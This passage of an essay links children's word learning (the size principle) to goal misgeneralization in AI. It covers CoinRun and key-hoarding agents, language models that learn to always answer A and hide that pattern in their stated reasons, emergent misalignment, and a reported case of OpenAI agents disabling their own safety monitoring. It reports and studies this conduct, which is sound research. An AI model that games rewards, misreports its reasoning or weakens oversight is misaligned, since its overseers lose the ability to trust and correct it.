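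Scoring the choice and the movement separately would therefore help. Researchers could give a robot a slotted screw and no screwdriver, along with a coin, a banknote and a metal disc slightly too thick for the slot. They would record which object it picked up first, and then whether it turned the screw. If the robot tried the disc, found that it didn't fit and switched to the coin, it would have learned something about the disc that it hadn't learned from any text or photograph.

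## What this implies for concepts and goals generalizing as people intend

A robot asked to tighten a screw might turn it with a coin from its owner's collection. The coin works, but the owner meant something narrower than the request, such as tightening the screw with a thing nobody minds scratching. A child learning a word has a similar problem, because any few examples fit many rules and the learner has to pick the one somebody meant. If an adult points to a rectangle of felt and says "dax", the word could cover things made of felt, rectangular things or things for dusting. Similarly, a program that earns points whenever it reaches a coin could learn to go to coins, or to the place where the coins have always been.

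### Three examples and two rules

Suppose a room contains 12 metal objects, and four of them have an edge that fits the slot of a screw and can turn it. An adult picks up three of those four and calls each one a dax. "Dax" could mean a metal thing or a thing that turns screws. A learner who only discards meanings that an example contradicts can't decide between them, because all three examples fit both meanings.

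Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that learners also consider how many things each rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| objects and the adult picks examples from them at random, each object has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up. The probability of a particular series X of n examples is therefore

P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

This is the *size principle*. The fewer things a rule covers, the more it gains from each example that fits it. For the three daxes, the probabilities are

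turns screws: (1/4)³ = 1/64

metal: (1/12)³ = 1/1,728

The first is 27 times the second, so the examples favor "turns screws" by 27 to 1. A single example would favor it by only 3 to 1. If "dax" meant any metal thing, it would be an odd coincidence that all three happened to fit the slot. (The formula allows the adult to pick the same object twice. If the three have to be different, there are 220 possible sets of metal objects and only four sets of screw-turners, and the ratio rises to 55 to 1.)

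The learner then multiplies this ratio by the odds it gave the two rules beforehand. A learner that initially thought "metal thing" nine times as likely would end up favoring "turns screws" by only 3 to 1. The shape bias that many children show can act as such a starting preference, so a child who strongly expects names to follow shape would need more evidence to learn a name that follows function.

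The 27 to 1 ratio depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a toddler who doesn't know the word grabs the same three things from anywhere in the room, and the adult calls each one a dax. The toddler was equally likely to grab them whatever "dax" means, and the adult would call them daxes under either rule, so the ratio is now 1 to 1. The examples still rule out some meanings, such as "wooden thing", but they no longer favor the smaller set, because nobody chose them for being daxes. A learner who applies the size principle therefore assumes that a teacher who knew the meaning chose the examples to fit it.

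People do seem to make this distinction. In another experiment from 2007, the same two researchers found that learners extended a new name much more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher presented the example than when someone who didn't know the word presented it. Lewis and Frank tried to replicate this in five experiments, four online and one in person. Together, these showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

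The size principle can't distinguish between rules that cover the same objects. If every metal object in the room fitted the slot, the rules "metal objects" and "objects that fit the slot" would cover the same 12 objects. Even a thousand examples would leave the odds between them unchanged, so the learner's choice would depend entirely on its starting preferences.

### New names for vision-language models

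Researchers have begun to use versions of the novel-name task to measure these preferences in models. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models and 30 adults with pictures of 90 things made with image generators. A third of the things were familiar, such as a chair, a third were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and a third resembled nothing real. Each had an invented name, such as "blomwich" for the chair.

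The team then altered every picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps each. For example, they removed parts one by one, bent the outline further, or made the surface slimier. They showed each model the original with its new name, then an altered version, and asked it to rate from 1 to 7 how much it agreed that both could have that name. The adults rated 800 pairs of pictures in the same way.

Models and people mostly agreed on which changes mattered. Changing an object's parts or outline lowered the ratings most, while changing its color made little difference to most models. The correlation between models' and people's ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change. So these models have something like a shape bias, even for objects they have never seen.

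But the models extended the names much too far. By the tenth step of removing parts or bending the outline, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Some of this may come from a tendency to agree. When shown pairs of completely different objects, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, still gave a 6 in 30 percent of cases. The researchers ran this check only on Qwen2-VL, and all five models they tested were small or fast models rather than the strongest available.

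By the last step, people also rated the altered invented objects about two points lower on average than the altered familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings of the two hardly differed. Tür and colleagues think this is because people believe that familiar kinds have a hidden nature that surface changes can't alter. Another possibility is that people know what a chair is for and can therefore judge which parts it can lose, but don't know which parts of an invented object are essential.

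The experiment can't test that explanation because it didn't vary function separately from shape. A corkscrew that loses its spiral changes shape and also stops working. No one seems to have published a test on models that sets shape against function, as Truxaw and colleagues did for children with the felt, the sandpaper and the sponge. It is therefore unknown whether models have a function bias.

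More is known about texture, which standard image classifiers, unlike people, tend to rely on. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) used pictures that combine the shape of one kind of thing with the texture of another. It reports that ordinary vision networks mostly classified these by texture, while networks that had also learned from language shifted markedly toward shape. This is what one would expect if people's names for things carry information about shape. The preferences may also depend on whether a model receives its examples as pictures or text, since *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that the same kind of model can generalize differently from the two.

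### A goal that matched only in training

Rewards, like names, can be ambiguous. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their best-known example uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

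The agent earned points only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, just as the two meanings of "dax" would be indistinguishable if every metal object fitted the slot. More levels of the same kind couldn't have separated the two goals. The network learned "go right", apparently because that was easier to learn.

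In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this by training an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and testing it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. They scored it differently from the original study, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple program that only moves right | 55.5 |
| Standard agent | 59.1 |
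| Agent pursuing both possible goals | 65.4 |
| Agent whose goal a person had confirmed | 71.7 |

In the first row, a program that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time, so the standard agent's 59 percent is not good evidence of partial success. Its extra 3.6 points could easily come from avoiding monsters, and the researchers saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

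The last two rows use the researchers' own method. It compares pictures from the new levels with what earned points in training and produces two candidate goals, which here corresponded to getting the coin and going right. It can then show a person a typical picture for each goal and ask which is correct. That single bit of information identified the correct goal, which 100,000 levels had not done. The agent also practiced in the new levels, unlike the standard agent, so the answer can't account for the whole improvement. The method is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so others can't easily check it.

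An easier solution is to vary the training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to select such levels automatically. *Regret* is the difference between the best reward an agent could have earned and the reward it earned. An agent that only runs right has a regret of 10 when it misses a coin worth 10 points, and zero when the coin is at the end. Training on the levels with the most regret therefore exposes the agent to the cases that separate the two goals. But this only helps if a designer thinks to build a game in which the coin can be elsewhere, and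 scores those levels correctly.

#### A yellow line and too many keys

One of the experiments resembles a novel-name task, with a reward in place of the name. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had extended its goal by color rather than shape. The experiment measured how a system extends a goal from one object to another, but the agent was a small network that had only seen mazes. Choosing the gem would be a problem only if the designers had meant the agent to seek lines.

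In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to treat collecting keys, a means to the goal, as part of the goal.

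### Always answering A

These agents knew nothing about coins or keys beyond their games, but language models, which know more, can also learn a rule that people didn't intend. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models on correctly labeled multiple-choice questions where the answer was always option A. The models learned to go by the answer's position, and the training also changed their behavior on kinds of questions it hadn't included.

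The paper also describes a 2023 experiment that involved no training. The researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Models then gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent. A lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because the models did better on the questions when the pattern was absent.

The models may have drawn a reasonable inference from the examples. If the options in ten four-option questions are shuffled, the probability that the correct answer comes first every time is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the rule is "choose A", the probability is 1. A learner that assumes a teacher picked the examples therefore has good reason to think position matters, unless it starts out almost certain that nobody setting a quiz wants an answer because of its letter. People start out nearly certain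 of this, and the models apparently gave it too little weight.

Language models can also learn a rule that is too broad. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization together with *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on narrow data, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly across many other subjects. If every example gives bad medical advice, the size principle would favor the narrower rule "give bad medical advice" over "do harm in general".

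The models may learn the wider rule because this kind of training usually scores them on predicting the answers, not on predicting which questions come up. The fact that all the questions were medical would then not be evidence for a narrower rule, as with the toddler who grabbed things from anywhere in the room. This is only a conjecture, and the resemblance to models that call too many things a dax may be a coincidence.

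### Concept alignment

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share goals. They propose using existing tools from cognitive science to pursue concept alignment, which they contrast with *value alignment*, the more familiar aim of building systems that share human values.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), explains why the order might matter. It analyzes *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what a person does and infers what they want. What people can want depends on how they understand the situation, so a system that overlooks this will systematically misjudge their values. The researchers therefore propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

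Functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual use, is an example. Suppose a woman with a loose screw walks to a shed 40 meters away for a screwdriver, although there is a coin on the table. A system that assumes she knows the coin would work has to conclude that she would rather walk 80 meters there and back than use it, and might hide the coins from her next time. If the system considers that she may think of coins only as money, it can't infer from the walk that she dislikes using them. She wanted the screw tight and would probably be grateful if the system suggested the coin.

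In this example, a system that knows fewer uses for a coin than the woman does would never suggest one, while a system that knows more may attribute its own knowledge to her. Getting better at affordances fixes only the first mistake. The formal argument is sound for the idealized learner it analyzes, but it doesn't measure how often today's language models make either mistake.

### From what objects can do to what people want

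Grounding may help goals generalize as people intend because many goals have physical reasons behind them. Suppose a household robot has learned not to leave knives within a toddler's reach. If it has tied the rule only to the word "knife", it may leave a razor blade on the table and lock away a rubber toy knife. If it knows that the rule is meant to prevent cuts, and that thin, hard edges cut, it can use property inference, as it might with a tool, to extend the rule to the razor blade and the lid of an open can.

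But a model that has learned what objects can be used for also has more ways to follow an instruction badly. Suppose someone who can't sleep asks a robot to stop a door from banging. It could wedge the door with a folded towel or a passport, or take the door off its hinges. All three would work and would count as correct on a test of affordances. A model can learn every possible use of an object and still choose one that nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that fails to do anything sensible.

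Their own experiments partly support both arguments. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave about the same estimate whether or not a coin was visible, so the agent may never have learned that the coin mattered. Better knowledge of the coin might have helped. By contrast, the agent that hoarded keys did use them to open chests.

Knowledge in one part of a system also needn't control what the system does. In CoinRun, the predicted reward was highest just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chooses actions kept the agent running through it in all 114 tests. What a system seems to value internally may therefore not reveal what it will do.

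The link between objects and goals is still mostly an analogy. Researchers have measured how vision-language models extend names, how a maze agent extends a goal by color, and how language models come to rely on an answer's position. Nobody seems to have measured whether models that are better at inferring an object's uses from its properties are also better at applying people's goals to new cases. One could test this by giving the same models a task with unnamed objects and a set of rules like the one about knives, and checking whether the scores correlate. General ability would probably raise both scores, so the comparison would have to control for it.

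#### The reply that models already understand what people mean

The passport example may seem far-fetched to a reader who uses chatbots, because a current model would almost certainly suggest the towel. Gjerde and colleagues' tests support this optimism. GPT-4o usually chose objects that met unstated requirements, such as that a replacement for a glass must not soak up the water. Tür and colleagues also found that models could learn a new name from a single picture, though they then applied it too widely.

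Language models also have a great advantage over the CoinRun agent because a person can tell them to get the coin, whereas the agent had only points to learn from. Text helps a model guess what people would accept, because it mostly records conventional uses. Hardly anyone writes about wedging doors with passports, but many people write about how annoying it is to replace one. Similarly, Casler and Kelemen's two-year-olds kept a tool for the job they had seen an adult do with it, and an adult who takes the design stance would ask what the tool's maker intended.

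I think this reply is right about ordinary requests but weaker where conventions give little guidance. It shows that models can infer what people mean, not that they will always act on it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2026 study by Young of models that reason before answering. In 55.4 percent of the cases where they followed a misleading hint, they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer to the user. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent.

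When agents act on real systems, a gap between what an instruction could permit and what the person giving it meant can be serious. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two agents had considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, but then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation for this.

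#### Instructions as evidence

Later that month, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the document covers how models should use earlier conversations and other context to do this. On this view, an instruction is evidence of what someone values, much as an example is evidence of what a word means.

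The document also warns against taking this too far. It criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

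These statements describe what OpenAI wants, not how its models behave. Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The size principle and CoinRun both suggest why that would matter. An example for which every plausible rule gives the same answer is like a CoinRun level with the coin at the far right. To teach a model the difference between following an instruction and doing what someone meant, the examples have to include cases like the passport, where the two differ.
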